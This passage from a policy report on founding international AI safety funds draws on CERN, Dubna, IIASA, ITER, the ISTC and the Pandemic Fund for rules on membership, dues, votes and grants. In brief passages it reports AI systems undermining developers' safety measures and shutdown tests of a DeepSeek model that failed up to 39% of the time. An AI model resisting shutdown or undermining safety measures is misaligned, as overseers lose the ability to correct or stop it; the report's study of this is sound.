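Dubna was the exception. The CERN Council's *Two-Hundred-and-Seventeenth Session of the Council* (2024) records that in June 2024 the Council "decided not to terminate" its agreement with the institute, which would otherwise have ended on 27 January 2025. Swissinfo's *CERN has not completely cut ties with Russia* reports that ending the agreement needed a two-thirds majority and that many countries abstained. Only Hungary clearly opposed a break. The agreement renews for five years at a time, so it should now last until January 2030.

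The link between CERN and Dubna is narrow. CERN's director-general, Gianotti (2024), confirmed in *News from the June 2024 CERN Council Session* that the restrictions of March 2022 remained in force. The two laboratories can continue existing work, but only with scientists who were already involved, and they may not start new joint projects.

CERN's spokesman defended the exception by pointing out that Dubna is an international organisation, much like CERN. But the CERN Council's *Decision-making in respect of renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022) had already noted that the Russian government provides most of Dubna's money. Physics Today puts the Russian share at nearly 80% of the budget and 93% of the employees. Critics also point out that Vladimir Putin visited Dubna for a meeting on defence and security in June 2024, a week before the Council met.

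The most detailed criticism comes from Hryn'ova (2026), a Ukrainian physicist who works on one of CERN's main experiments, in *Scientific Research as a Weapon in Russia's Hybrid War in Europe*. Factories across the river from the institute make cruise missiles and military drones, and a missile designed in Dubna struck a children's hospital in Kyiv in July 2024. Hryn'ova argues that the institute's training programmes and joint projects made recent improvements in these weapons possible. Her evidence comes largely from the institute's published research plans and a history of the town by its former mayor. These documents are good evidence of close contact between the institute and the factories, but they can't show how much the institute contributed, since the factories have decades of expertise of their own. Ukraine sanctioned the institute in August 2025.

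Founders of an AI fund could draw opposite lessons from Dubna. Its international status kept a channel open when CERN closed the others, and that channel may be valuable after the war. But the same status let a mainly Russian institute keep its ties to CERN when Russia's national laboratories lost theirs. A fund that links to an international body in a rival country should check who finances that body, who works there and which companies use its research.

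China is now the better example of an outsider that works closely with CERN. 孙 (2026) reported in *欧洲核子研究中心与中国机构签约，机制性对话重启* that CERN and a group of 25 Chinese universities and institutes had just renewed their cooperation agreement in Beijing. Chinese teams build detectors and accelerator parts and help with computing, although China is not a CERN member state.

### Plans for a "CERN for AI"

Several current proposals would also start with allies. The most detailed is *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), published by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. It proposes a European institution that would study how to make AI trustworthy and build its own advanced systems. The institution would cost €30 to 35 billion over three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. A safety fund could cost far less, and sharing its work would usually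 be less risky because the fund would not aim to produce the most capable models.

The founders would be the EU states, their partners in the European Economic Area, Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Other countries could later become full or partial members.

*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) proposed three tiers for this network of state testing bodies shortly before its first meeting. The paper was written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank.

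| Plan and tier | What it could see | What it could vote on | What it would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| European plan: full member | High-security models and research | Decisions of the institution | A large contribution |
| European plan: partial member | Low-security research, and products that run in the cloud | Nothing | A smaller contribution |
| Institute network: core member | Everything the network shares | All network decisions | Leadership of working groups, help with running the network |
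| Institute network: associate | Selected shared material | Nothing, but it could attend some decision-making | Work in the groups, relevant information |
| Institute network: observer | Selected material for particular projects | Nothing | Expert advice |

Benefits would depend only partly on rank. The European institution would share products and revenue among those who contributed money or research. Universities and companies from non-member countries could also join particular programmes under strict security rules, so a Chinese university could in principle take part without China joining. In the institute network, a joint budget could pay for working groups and help members that couldn't otherwise afford to participate. Adan and colleagues suggested voluntary contributions at first, then perhaps a formula based on factors such as national income.

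They proposed two ways to include China. The Chinese government could become a non-voting associate and cooperate where interests overlap, or the network could admit individual experts and institutions as observers. The candidates included the computer scientist Andrew Yao, a governance institute at Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, the state think tank that tests models. CAICT would be the most sensitive choice because it belongs to a ministry.

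Temporary working groups would be the easiest place to try this. If a project with a Chinese laboratory went badly, the problems would end when the project did, and the members would know more about whether to repeat it. Adan and colleagues thought it might be best to keep tests bearing on national security among institutes whose governments already share intelligence. They also advised companies not to give the whole network access to unreleased models, so even a club of allies may need a smaller group with more access.

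China might refuse a lower rank than Kenya or Singapore. CERN and Dubna avoided this problem in 2014 by becoming observers at each other's councils, which gave them equal status but no votes. The institute network and China's AI safety association could do the same.

### The case for an allied club

The clearest advantage of starting with allies is speed. EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing programme, began operating ten months after its proposal, according to the Centre for Future Generations, while the IAEA took about 3.6 years. Suppose each year's delay in starting a fund adds 0.5 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. Starting 2.8 years sooner would then lower the risk by 1.4 points, close to the 1.7 points from a rival's membership in the earlier example of two blocs. The real difference may be smaller, because EuroHPC could use existing EU law, which a fund with American or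 Japanese members could not. EuroHPC also had trouble recruiting staff later.

Allies can also share more, at least within a small group, including private test questions, details of real cyberattacks and the results of tests on unreleased models. Much of this work would never begin if every member's government could read the proposals.

The most ambitious argument is that a club can reward good conduct. In 2015, the economist William Nordhaus proposed "climate clubs" to stop countries from leaving the cost of cutting emissions to others. Members would agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a tariff on all imports from non-members. Countries would join because staying out would cost more than complying. In his modelling, agreements without penalties led to only small emissions cuts, while a fairly small tariff could sustain a large club that made deep cuts.

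An AI club would need benefits that it could withhold from outsiders, which rules out published research. Members could recognise each other's safety tests, so a developer would have to pass only once to sell in every member country. Suppose the club's conditions cost a Chinese company $40 million a year in testing and delays. The company would have a reason to comply if access to these markets were worth $60 million a year in profit, but not if it were worth $25 million. Open-weight models weaken this incentive because customers can download them without buying anything. Governments could still require their own hospitals and ministries to use only models that had passed the tests.

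Market access and computing time make better rewards than safety methods, because withholding them doesn't directly make anyone's AI less safe.

Nordhaus's incentive also works only if a country can qualify by changing the conduct the club wants to change. Under the European plan, members might have to meet standards on democracy, human rights and the rule of law. Those may be good reasons to keep China from seeing sensitive models. But if China could never meet the conditions, however safe its AI became, the prospect of joining would give it no reason to make its AI safer. A club that wants to influence China should offer at least one lower tier that depends only on safety practices, such as publishing test results and reporting incidents.

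### Rival blocs and late entry

The main argument against an allied club is that the excluded countries will form their own and the division will last. Dubna's history gives this some support. CERN and Dubna cooperated for decades, but the Soviet Union never joined CERN, and the single world accelerator that physicists planned was never built. Poland, a founder of Dubna, joined CERN only in 1991, after its communist government had fallen.

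Late entry becomes harder because the early members write the rules. Under the European plan, changing the expansion policy could require a supermajority of all full members and another of the founders, so a minority of founders could block a change that would let outsiders join. Technical choices also become fixed. If allies spent five years developing a chip monitor without Chinese engineers, those engineers could only judge the finished product. The founders should therefore include them in verification research as outside partners from the start, whatever the founders decide about China's membership.

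Separate organisations also have some advantages. Dubna gave CERN a counterpart with its own budget and staff, and exchanges with it were simpler than bringing the Soviet Union into CERN's budget disputes. Rival blocs can also lose members or share them. China withdrew from Dubna in 1965 after falling out with Moscow, and Poland belonged to both laboratories for about three decades after 1991. An allied AI fund that let its members join other bodies would give countries such as Brazil and Indonesia less reason to choose sides.

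### Whether China's new organisation is another Dubna

The World AI Cooperation Organization, which China and 28 other countries agreed in July to set up, resembles Dubna in several ways. In both cases, a power outside the Western-led body created an international organisation on its own territory, with partners that mostly lacked comparable expertise. Western governments may suspect that China will control the new organisation, just as Vannikov suspected that the United States controlled CERN. China might have wanted such an organisation even if it had belonged to the network of AI safety institutes, so its absence from that network may explain only part of the decision.

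Dubna did the same kind of physics as CERN and opened with one of the world's most powerful accelerators, so it had something to offer in exchange. To be the closest parallel to Dubna, the new organisation would have to do safety research, but it has announced no such programme so far and its aims are much wider than safety. An allied fund would at present find more suitable research partners at the Shanghai AI Laboratory or Tsinghua.

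The two could still cooperate on a few practical matters, such as testing imported AI systems in local languages and reporting incidents. If the organisation later set up a safety laboratory with its own budget and published its results, the fund could propose a staff exchange like the one CERN and Dubna began in 1960, with each side sending a handful of researchers for six months.

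## Using a neutral institute or parallel funds: the IIASA example

Governments can support research with a rival without sitting on a board together. In a neutral institute, the members are scientific academies or foundations, and researchers from both sides work in a country both accept. With parallel funding, each side pays its own teams to work on an agreed list of problems, and all the teams publish their results.

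The closest precedent for a neutral institute is the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna. Scientific organisations from the United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries founded it in 1972.

### How academies got around a diplomatic dispute

Advisers to President Lyndon Johnson suggested an East-West institute in 1966, as one of several small steps to improve relations with the Soviet bloc. It would study problems common to all industrial countries, such as pollution, traffic and running hospitals. Johnson asked McGeorge Bundy, his former national security adviser and by then head of the Ford Foundation, to pursue the idea. Bundy's Soviet counterpart was Jermen Gvishiani, a senior science official and the premier's son-in-law. The fullest account is McDonald's (1998) *Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide*. McDonald worked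 at the institute and relied mostly on American documents.

East Germany was the main obstacle. Moscow wanted it to be a member, but neither the United States nor West Germany recognised it as a state. The negotiators got around this by making scientific organisations the members, although governments still supplied most of the money. The US National Science Foundation, a government agency, paid the private National Academy of Sciences, which paid the institute. An AI institute could handle Taiwan in a similar way. The International Science Council already has member organisations from both Beijing and Taipei.

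The Soviets pulled out of a planning meeting in June 1968 at the last moment because of a crisis over Berlin. According to a 1992 talk by Raiffa, a Harvard professor who became the first director, the other countries considered going ahead without them but decided that nobody would take such an institute seriously. In August 1968 Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia, with no visible effect on the talks. The twelve organisations signed the charter in London in October 1972, six years after the first suggestion. The IAEA, a treaty organisation, took only 3.6 years to set up, so avoiding a treaty did not make IIASA quicker.

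### Sharing the costs and the jobs

The United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to pay a third of the budget, and the other members would split the rest equally. The plan at first assumed six other members, so each would pay a sixth as much as a superpower, whatever its size. Bulgaria ended up paying the same as Japan. Raiffa had not expected the Soviets to match the American contribution, but they offered to, and in convertible currency, which was much more useful than the roubles they gave the IAEA. Some members may have paid in their own currencies, since Tibor Vasko, who signed for Czechoslovakia, told IIASA that the charter needed an annex on such payments.

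The superpowers also divided the top jobs, with an American as director and a Soviet as chairman of the governing council. Gvishiani held the chair until 1987, according to SourceWatch's *International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis*. He also proposed making English the only official language. The voting rules gave each bloc an effective veto over important decisions, but Raiffa remembered only one real vote, on where to put the institute. Members settled everything else by talking until they found wording they could all accept.

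Hiring took longer to resolve. Western members wanted the director to choose the researchers, while Moscow wanted to control which of its scientists went abroad. After about six months they agreed that the Soviets would submit long lists of names and Raiffa would choose from them. If nobody was suitable, the Soviets could add more. Within a few years the directors were asking for particular people. An AI institute could begin with the same arrangement if Beijing insisted on approving its researchers.

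Money was slow to reach the institute's staff at first. A Soviet deputy director, often in Moscow, had to sign every cheque, and Raiffa recalled waiting three weeks to spend $50. The Ford Foundation solved the problem by giving him $300,000 to use as he saw fit. He spent from this fund and then asked the council to replenish it, which the council always did. A foundation reluctant to pay for a whole AI institute could still provide a similar fund.

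### What the institute produced

IIASA attracted eminent scientists in its early years, including the mathematician George Dantzig and the economist Tjalling Koopmans. Its ecologists studied outbreaks of the spruce budworm, a forest pest, and it held a conference on climate change in 1978, according to IIASA (2017). James Vaupel, an American demographer, and Anatoli Yashin, a Russian mathematician, met there in 1981. They wrote at least 13 papers together at the institute and kept collaborating after they left.

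The institute's work most relevant to AI is a computer model of acid rain, which it began building in the 1980s. The model estimated how much each country's pollution harmed its neighbours and what it would cost to reduce. European governments used it to negotiate a 1994 agreement on sulphur emissions. They could disagree about who should make the cuts while accepting the same calculations. Governments would need to accept an AI verification tool in the same way, though they have much stronger reasons to hide how they train an AI system than how much sulphur their power stations emit.

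McDonald found little evidence that the understanding scientists gained through friendly contact at IIASA systematically influenced policy in any member country.

The institute also avoided subjects that might cause political trouble. In 1974 the council rejected a summer study of the economics of deep-sea mining because countries were negotiating a treaty on the law of the sea. Gvishiani kept population off the agenda because Moscow considered population growth a capitalist problem. Three years later Soviet reviewers complained that the institute was doing no work on population. An AI institute might avoid military systems for similar reasons, even if those systems were among the greatest dangers.

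### Spying allegations and the American withdrawal

Raiffa tried to give spies nothing to find. The institute did no secret research, and he kept no confidential files and never locked his office. He suspected some of his staff worked for intelligence agencies but tolerated them, which dismayed American officials. McDonald thinks the suspected Soviet and East European agents were mostly watching their own countries' researchers.

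In 1981 the British magazine *Now!* accused Arkady Belozerov, the Soviet official in charge of the institute's external relations, of spying on North Sea oil exploration. Belozerov denied it but resigned immediately to protect the institute. In 1998 people still disagreed about the classified evidence of Soviet misuse. Some believed it fully justified American fears, while others called it an embarrassment to the American intelligence services.

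By then Ronald Reagan was president, and his administration wanted to stop paying. Officials complained that the research was poor, that the Soviets offered too little in return and that other programmes deserved the money more. They later raised national security as well. Congress restored the money for 1982 and rejected the first three arguments, but left the judgement on security to the president. In March 1982 the White House confirmed its decision to end funding, also citing martial law in Poland. The National Academy of Sciences had reviewed the classified documents and wanted to remain a member, but it withdrew at the end of the year.

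Private money then kept the United States in the institute. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, an independent society, took over the American membership on 1 January 1983. It raised $1.15 million that year, some of it from companies that had already supported projects at IIASA. This covered 57% of the American dues and left a gap of about $870,000.

The Soviets continued to pay, but they almost left too. Senior officials had decided to withdraw because they saw no reason to contribute if the US government did not. Gvishiani won over his new superior, who then persuaded Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, did leave, and British membership ended because the organisation that offered to replace it could not raise the money.

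The American Academy could never pay the full dues. By 1987 it was paying about half, and most East European members had reduced their hard-currency payments in proportion. The US government had begun to consider grants for individual projects, but each review took 14 or 15 months. In 1989 the Academy said it would leave unless the government restored its support. President George H. W. Bush agreed to do so that December, partly because the Cold War was ending and partly because he wanted more international research on climate change.

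The non-governmental structure kept the two sides in contact, but it could not fully replace the government's money. It also worked better on the American side, where a second academy and private donors were willing to act without the White House. Soviet membership depended on a decision by the country's leaders, and a Chinese academy would also need official approval to stay. A similar AI institute would therefore be better protected against a change of policy in Washington than in Beijing.

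IIASA outlived the Cold War, which had led to its creation. Its member organisations now come from Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and the Middle East, according to Altiorem, an online library on sustainable finance. China joined in 2002 through its National Natural Science Foundation. In 2019 the institute had 417 researchers from 52 countries, according to IYBSSD 2022, the website of an international science campaign.

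### Whether it would work for AI

IIASA shows that scientists from hostile countries can work together for years on subjects that neither side wants to keep secret. The United States led the world in systems analysis, and the Americans who proposed the institute thought everyone would gain if the Soviets learned it from them. Everyone would also gain if rivals learned some AI safety research, but some of it also makes AI more capable, a problem that IIASA rarely faced. An AI institute modelled on IIASA should work with published models and leave private ones to other organisations.

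Computers would cause more trouble at an AI institute than they did at IIASA, because they would be its main equipment rather than one tool among several. In 1970 Soviet negotiators hinted that IIASA should be exempt from the American embargo on computer exports to the Soviet Union, but they did not pursue the idea. During the 1980s IIASA changed its international computer connections to meet American security concerns, and in 1989 two experts from AT&T Bell Laboratories inspected its systems. At an AI institute, the US licensing rules on advanced chips would probably apply to computer accounts for visitors from Beijing.

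### Agendas that scientists already share

Researchers from both sides have already agreed on much of what such an institute could study. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, whose Venice meeting proposed the global funds, met again in Shanghai in July 2025 and in London in April 2026. In Shanghai, participants warned that some AI systems already show an ability and a tendency to undermine their developers' safety measures. They called for mandatory safety tests, red lines that countries could verify, and research on systems that are safe by design.

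In London the scientists turned to the spread of cyberattacks and biological misuse. They warned that groups with limited technical skills could acquire some state-level cyberattack methods within a year, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). Zhang Ya-Qin, a co-founder of the dialogues, said after the Venice meeting that many governments, including China's, had used the group's statements in making policy. His remark is weak evidence of influence because it comes from the organisers' own announcement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*.

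*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is closer to a research programme. It came out of a meeting in April 2025 of more than 100 people from 11 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. They took part as individuals. Their examples of "areas of mutual interest", where competitors could gain by sharing, include:

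- the thresholds at which a risk becomes unacceptable;
- warnings that a new system could help criminals anywhere in the world;
- records of serious AI incidents, and shared systems for collecting them;
- lessons about which risk-management frameworks work;
- some methods of verification.

The contributors saw limits even within these topics. For example, a developer could warn its competitors about a dangerous ability without explaining how its testers had brought it out.

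The 2026 edition, with participants from 13 countries, added the safety of open-weight models as a shared international interest and prioritized verification devices built into AI hardware. Governments have meanwhile taken up incident reporting. The system that Washington and Beijing proposed in September would cover AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). The two governments may well have had this idea without the scientists' help.

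### Whether the agendas have led to joint work

The clearest results so far are documents that people from both sides wrote together. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* had lead writers from Harvard, Cambridge and the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI. Its companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as recording what they do and being able to interrupt them. The report draws on practices from leading developers and on rules in the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union.

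Several leaders of the dialogues, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, also wrote a 2024 article in *Science* on extreme AI risks. But a first version appeared in October 2023, the month the dialogues began, so the meetings are very unlikely to have been its main cause. The Safe AI Forum, which runs the dialogues, has ongoing projects with international experts on topics such as how people might lose control of AI, according to MATS's *Safe AI Forum*. This work is closer to policy and threat analysis than to experiments.

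Joint experiments that grew out of these agendas are harder to find. In July 2026 the Chinese state think tank CAICT invited organisations around the world to pool resources for testing AI models, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The invitation's effect will depend on whether foreign testers accept. American and Chinese safety researchers were also publishing together long before the first dialogue, so a new joint paper would not by itself show that an agenda had worked.

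Rivalry between countries is only part of the difficulty, because even competitors under the same government can recognise a common interest and fail to act on it. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI, both American companies, nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models.

Foundation money could help, but there is little public record of Western foundations paying Chinese laboratories for AI safety research. Chinese rules on foreign non-profits discourage such grants, as does American suspicion of them. Parallel funding avoids cross-border grants.

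### How parallel funds would work

An American foundation and a Chinese science agency could agree on a question, publish matching calls for proposals and each fund a team in its own country. For example, each could spend $1 million on studying whether AI agents accept being shut down. The teams could agree on their methods in advance, test the same published models, exchange code and try to reproduce each other's results.

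The US National Science Foundation and its Chinese counterpart used this kind of arrangement in the late 2010s for joint projects on food, energy and water. The nuclear laboratories' exchange in the 1990s worked much the same way.

Separate budgets do not remove legal limits on the cooperation itself. The proposed US rule on federal grants would apply even if the Chinese team paid all its own costs, so a private foundation would be a safer American partner than a federal agency.

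The two funds would also lack a common way to decide what counts as proof. Fangcun's shutdown tests of DeepSeek's model gave a failure rate of 39% or 2%, depending on the instructions. If an American team used one set of instructions and a Chinese team used the other, one team would report a serious danger and the other a minor one, though both had measured correctly. The funds could agree on the instructions beforehand and name a referee, perhaps Singapore's AI safety institute. But they would have to do this again for each new kind of test, while researchers in a joint institute could settle such questions as they worked.

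Some research also needs equipment that neither side controls alone. The 2025 Singapore Consensus recommends double-blind testing, in which the testers cannot directly access a model's weights and the developer cannot see exactly which tests they run. Someone has to operate the computer that holds both the weights and the tests. Chinese and American developers would each be reluctant to put an unreleased model on a machine run by the other country's fund. A neutral institute could run one system for both, if it could get the chips and both sides trusted its security.

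Separate funding would do the most harm to verification tools. An engineer who helps design a chip monitor learns which shortcuts the team rejected and which weaknesses it could not fix. Someone who receives only the finished plans has to work this out, and may wonder whether the designers left a flaw on purpose. It would help if separately funded teams exchanged plans and tried to break each other's designs, but by then they would already have made the most important choices.

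The two funds could make an exception for this work by sending engineers to a joint workshop at a neutral site. Each fund would pay its own engineers, who would design the monitor together and take identical copies home to test.

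## Writing the rules on money, votes and withdrawal

A fund's written rules matter most when a member pays late, blocks a grant or leaves. Founders who admit China will want protection against a Chinese departure, but the same clauses must cover the United States. The US stopped funding IIASA in 1982, and in January 2026 it ordered its withdrawal from 66 international organisations. One was the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine, which had steered Soviet weapons scientists into civilian work with American support for 30 years, according to Euromaidan Press' *Trump cuts US from nuclear non-proliferation center* (2026).

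### Three arrangements with rivals as members

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Its seven members are China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United States and Euratom, which represents Europe. They signed the founding agreement in November 2006. Europe pays almost half the construction cost and the other six split the rest equally, according to standard wording in Law Insider's *The ITER Project Clause Samples*. That comes to about 9% each. The project was nine years behind schedule by 2025, as Bucknall and colleagues note. In October 2025, the European Court of Auditors warned that the estimate for Europe's share had risen by €4.2 billion to €25.8 billion, according to Feore's *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global* (2026).

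The International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research so they would not sell their skills to other governments. The European Union, Japan, Russia and the United States agreed to create it in 1992. It financed more than 2,700 projects with over $850 million in its first 17 years, according to WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates*. Most of the money came from the West and Japan, while Russia supplied the headquarters building and many of the scientists. The centre is therefore better evidence about paying a rival's researchers than about sharing costs with one.

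The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank has hosted since 2022, helps poorer countries detect and contain outbreaks. It is the best test of whether rivals will pay into a shared fund to guard against a common catastrophe. China and the United States were both founding contributors, according to the Pandemic Fund's *Contributors* page. The World Bank's *Pandemic Fund Trust Fund Financial Report* (2025) shows that by 30 June 2025 China had paid all of its $50 million pledge and the United States had paid $700 million of its $1,117 million pledge. Russia is not listed as a contributor. Its deputy health minister attended a G20 health ministers' meeting in June 2022, while governments were raising money for the fund, according to BenarNews' *G20 nations pledge $1B to global pandemic fund*.

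So rivals will pay into the same fund, but China's payment was only about 3% of what the Pandemic Fund had received. The money also buys things that give neither rival an advantage. The fund's *Strengthening Global Health Security* (2026) lists better laboratories and training for more than 140,000 health workers. An AI fund would probably want a larger Chinese share and would spend it on more sensitive work.

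### Size and currency of contributions

Founders can set compulsory dues or rely on voluntary pledges. Dues look more predictable, but governments can fail to pay them. The United States is responsible for 22% of the dues at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), and China for 20%. By 31 May 2026, neither had paid its dues for that year, according to FAO's *Regular Programme Contributions* (2026). The United States also owed about $90 million and €58 million from earlier years, while China owed nothing from those years.

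Pledges are easier to obtain than signed agreements, but also easier to drop. In mid-2025 the Pandemic Fund was still waiting for signed agreements on $417 million of pledges, all from the United States. A new AI fund should therefore plan its grants around signed agreements, and preferably around money it has already received. A widening gap between pledged and signed amounts would be an early warning that some pledges may be dropped.

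A minimum fund size also helps. Under the Pandemic Fund's *Financial Intermediary Fund for Pandemic Prevention, Preparedness and Response Governance Framework* (2022), the board could not approve any project until at least three contributors had signed for a total of $200 million, so no government had to worry about being the only one to pay. A contributor needed $1 million to join the fund and, after the first months, normally $10 million to join a group with a vote.

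Cash in a convertible currency is the simplest form of payment, and it avoids the trouble the IAEA had with Soviet roubles. The Pandemic Fund's contributors signed agreements in nine currencies, all convertible, and China paid in dollars. The fund carries some exchange-rate risk on money it has not yet received, but this is minor compared with the benefit of letting a finance ministry budget in its own currency.

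ITER's members pay mostly in equipment. Each has a national agency that orders its share of the parts from its own industry and ships them to France. Parliaments like this because the money stays at home, and every member's engineers learn to build part of a fusion reactor. But the parts have to fit together, so one late delivery can hold up everybody. It is hard to say how much of the nine-year delay is due to paying in equipment, because a reactor that nobody had built before would have been slow in any case. ITER still needs a lot of cash, and in 2023 the ITER Organization received €541 million in cash and recorded €82 million in contributions in kind.

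Most AI safety projects don't have to fit together like reactor parts, so a fund has less reason to accept the delays that come with contributions in kind. It could still take seconded engineers, who are often scarcer than money, and computing time that its grantees have asked for. If donated computing time expires unused, or several projects are waiting for one member's delivery, the fund is accepting too much in kind.

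### Limits on one contributor's share

If a contributor leaves after the first of three years, the fund loses two-thirds of that contributor's share. The loss is 13% of the three-year total if the member was paying 20%, and 27% if it was paying 40%. The United States had supplied 40% of the money the Pandemic Fund had received by mid-2025, so its departure would damage that fund far more than China's would.

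After the United States decided in January 2025 to withdraw from the World Health Organization, the agency cut staff and reduced its spending for 2026–27 by 20%, according to Caixin's *$500 Million Pledge Makes China Top WHO Donor After U.S. Withdrawal* (2025). China then pledged $500 million over five years and became the largest state donor. Other donors promised over $170 million, and the members accepted higher fees, BusinessWorld reported. A government that leaves a mixed fund to punish a rival may increase that rival's influence.

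A cap on contributions limits this risk but can also mean refusing money. If the other members pay $60 million and no member may provide more than 25% of the total, the largest contributor can give only $20 million. It would be better to accept the extra money, give no votes for it and put it into a reserve. The founders should watch whether other members cut their payments because they expect the largest contributor to make up the difference. They should also worry if staff start clearing drafts with one government before the board sees them.

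### Earmarks

A contributor may want to choose what its money pays for, or to rule out certain uses. The ISTC let each funding government decide which approved projects to finance, so a parliament could see exactly what its money had paid for. But a good project without a sponsor gets nothing. A fund that allows this should count the proposals that reviewers ranked highly but no government would support. If the number grows, the members are running separate programmes under a shared administration.

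Forbidding one use of a donor's money can do little harm to a pooled fund. Suppose the United States gives $40 million of a $100 million fund and forbids the fund to spend it on Chinese teams, as the proposed American rule on federal grants might require. The condition would not change any awards unless Chinese teams won more than the $60 million from other donors. American critics could rightly object that the American money frees other money for China, but separate accounts would at least show where each dollar went.

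A sensible clause would let governments exclude recipients by country but limit earmarks by topic to perhaps a third of each contribution.

### Votes

If votes are proportional to contributions, large contributors have more power, but how much more depends on the majority required. Suppose the United States pays 40% of a fund, China 20% and several allies the rest. If decisions need two-thirds of the votes, the United States can block any decision, because the other members have only 60%. China can't block one alone, and it would notice this before signing. Raising the threshold above 80% would give China a veto too, along with any group of small members that together pay more than a fifth.

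ITER requires unanimity for its biggest decisions, including the choice of director-general, the total budget, changes in cost shares and the admission of new members, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006). On most other matters, the members try to agree and, if they fail, vote with weights that reflect their contributions. The unanimity rule protects each government from an unwelcome new partner or a larger bill, but it also lets one government block a necessary budget increase.

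The Pandemic Fund goes further in separating votes from money. Its board has 21 votes: nine for contributing governments, nine for countries that can receive grants, one for foundations and two for civil society groups. According to Transparency International Global Health's *Why the World Bank’s Pandemic Fund Must Get Governance and Accountability Right*, recipients got as many votes as contributing governments only after critics said the first design was too dominated by donors.

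The fund allocates its nine contributor seats by first dividing the governments' total contributions by nine. Any government that has given more than the result gets its own seat. The fund then divides the remaining money by the remaining seats and repeats the test until no other government qualifies. The smaller contributors form groups that share seats. The Pandemic Fund's *Governing Board* page lists the United States with its own seat and China sharing one with Saudi Arabia, whose official is the main representative. Since nobody may hold more than one vote, the United States gets at most one for its $700 million, while China gets a share of one for its $50 million.

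The board first tries to reach consensus, which allows a member to record an objection without blocking the proposal. If that fails, the proposal needs two-thirds of the contributors' votes and two-thirds of the recipients' votes. When all ten contributor votes are present, four objections on that side are enough to block it, and neither the United States nor China can do so alone.

An AI fund could combine the two systems by requiring unanimity to admit new members or change the rules, and a two-thirds vote, with each member's vote counting equally, to pass the yearly budget. Giving each bloc a veto, as IIASA did, is riskier for a fund that makes dozens of awards a year. If members regularly vote with their bloc regardless of what reviewers thought of a proposal, the board probably has too much say over grants. Repeated postponement of decisions suggests that the voting threshold is too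 high.

### Choosing the grants

The board can pick projects itself or let independent experts rank them. Governments want some control because they have to defend the spending at home. But a board whose members trade favours will fund weaker science, and rival powers have more favours to trade than most governments.

The ISTC's procedure shows how to involve several governments without taking years. Its *Statute* (1994) required the director to send each proposal to at least one scientific adviser from every member within five days. Each adviser could get up to three expert reviews and had 30 days to reply. The board then normally had at least 45 days to consider the proposal and had to take it up at the first meeting after that. Since the board met at least four times a year, a proposal that needed no changes should have had an answer within about six months. An AI fund should aim to be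 faster, because a test designed for one generation of models may be out of date by the next.

The centre's board also needed the consent of the state where the work would take place before it could approve a project. China would probably insist on the same. Requiring consent is reasonable because it helps protect researchers, but a government could use it to keep its scientists away from awkward topics. The fund should publish the number of refusals by country and topic, without naming the applicants.

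At the Pandemic Fund, a panel of up to 20 experts assesses proposals and the board decides. An AI fund could go further and allow its board to reject a recommended grant only for a reason written into the rules, such as a breach of export law or a risk of leakage. Staff can then check the scores for bias. If Chinese reviewers rate Chinese proposals a point higher than everyone else does, or American reviewers do the same for American ones, the fund should stop letting reviewers score proposals from their own country. It is also a bad sign if each country's share of the grants moves steadily towards its share of the contributions, because this usually means that governments are pressing for grants that match what they paid in.

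### Access to the results

Publishing everything is the best default for safety research. Some results will be too sensitive to publish, and the founders have to decide which of those members may use and which a former member may keep.

ITER's members must give one another a free, permanent licence to inventions they make for the project, for use in publicly funded fusion research. For commercial fusion, they must offer licences on terms no worse than they offer anybody else. Members keep ownership of knowledge they already had, and the agreement has a separate, stricter procedure for trade secrets. No member has to hand over technology if doing so would breach its own export controls. All licences remain in force after a member withdraws.

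Under ISTC rules, the scientists' institute owned the invention, but a funding government normally got an exclusive commercial licence for its own territory. This would be a poor rule for AI safety. If a fund's American backers held exclusive American rights to a method for keeping AI agents under control, a Chinese company selling in the United States might have to leave the method out of its products.

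ITER's permanent licences suit a safety fund much better, because the founders want countries to go on using the fund's safety methods even after they leave. But no clause can make a former member forget private test questions, and nobody could check that it had deleted its copies. The fund should therefore share with each member only what it could tolerate that country keeping if it left after a quarrel.

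The export-control exception also lets a government withhold a great deal, because it can cite its own law each time. Members may also describe new work as old to keep it outside the licence. Founders could ask each member to list what it is bringing to a project before work starts. If members keep adding to the list afterwards, the clause is not working.

### Audit

Members can have the fund audited by each country's own auditors, an outside firm or a team drawn from several members. Using national auditors causes the least friction but also the most suspicion. ITER has a financial audit board with one person from each member, none of whom may take instructions from their government. Every two years, an independent assessor with full access to staff and records also examines how well the managers run the project.

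A government that financed an ISTC project could inspect it inside the laboratory on 20 days' notice, and auditors could ask for records for up to two years after the project ended. The institute could close off any part of its site unrelated to the project. These terms still gave outsiders a lot of access to former weapons laboratories, and they probably contributed to the Russian security agencies' complaint that the centre exposed the country to espionage.

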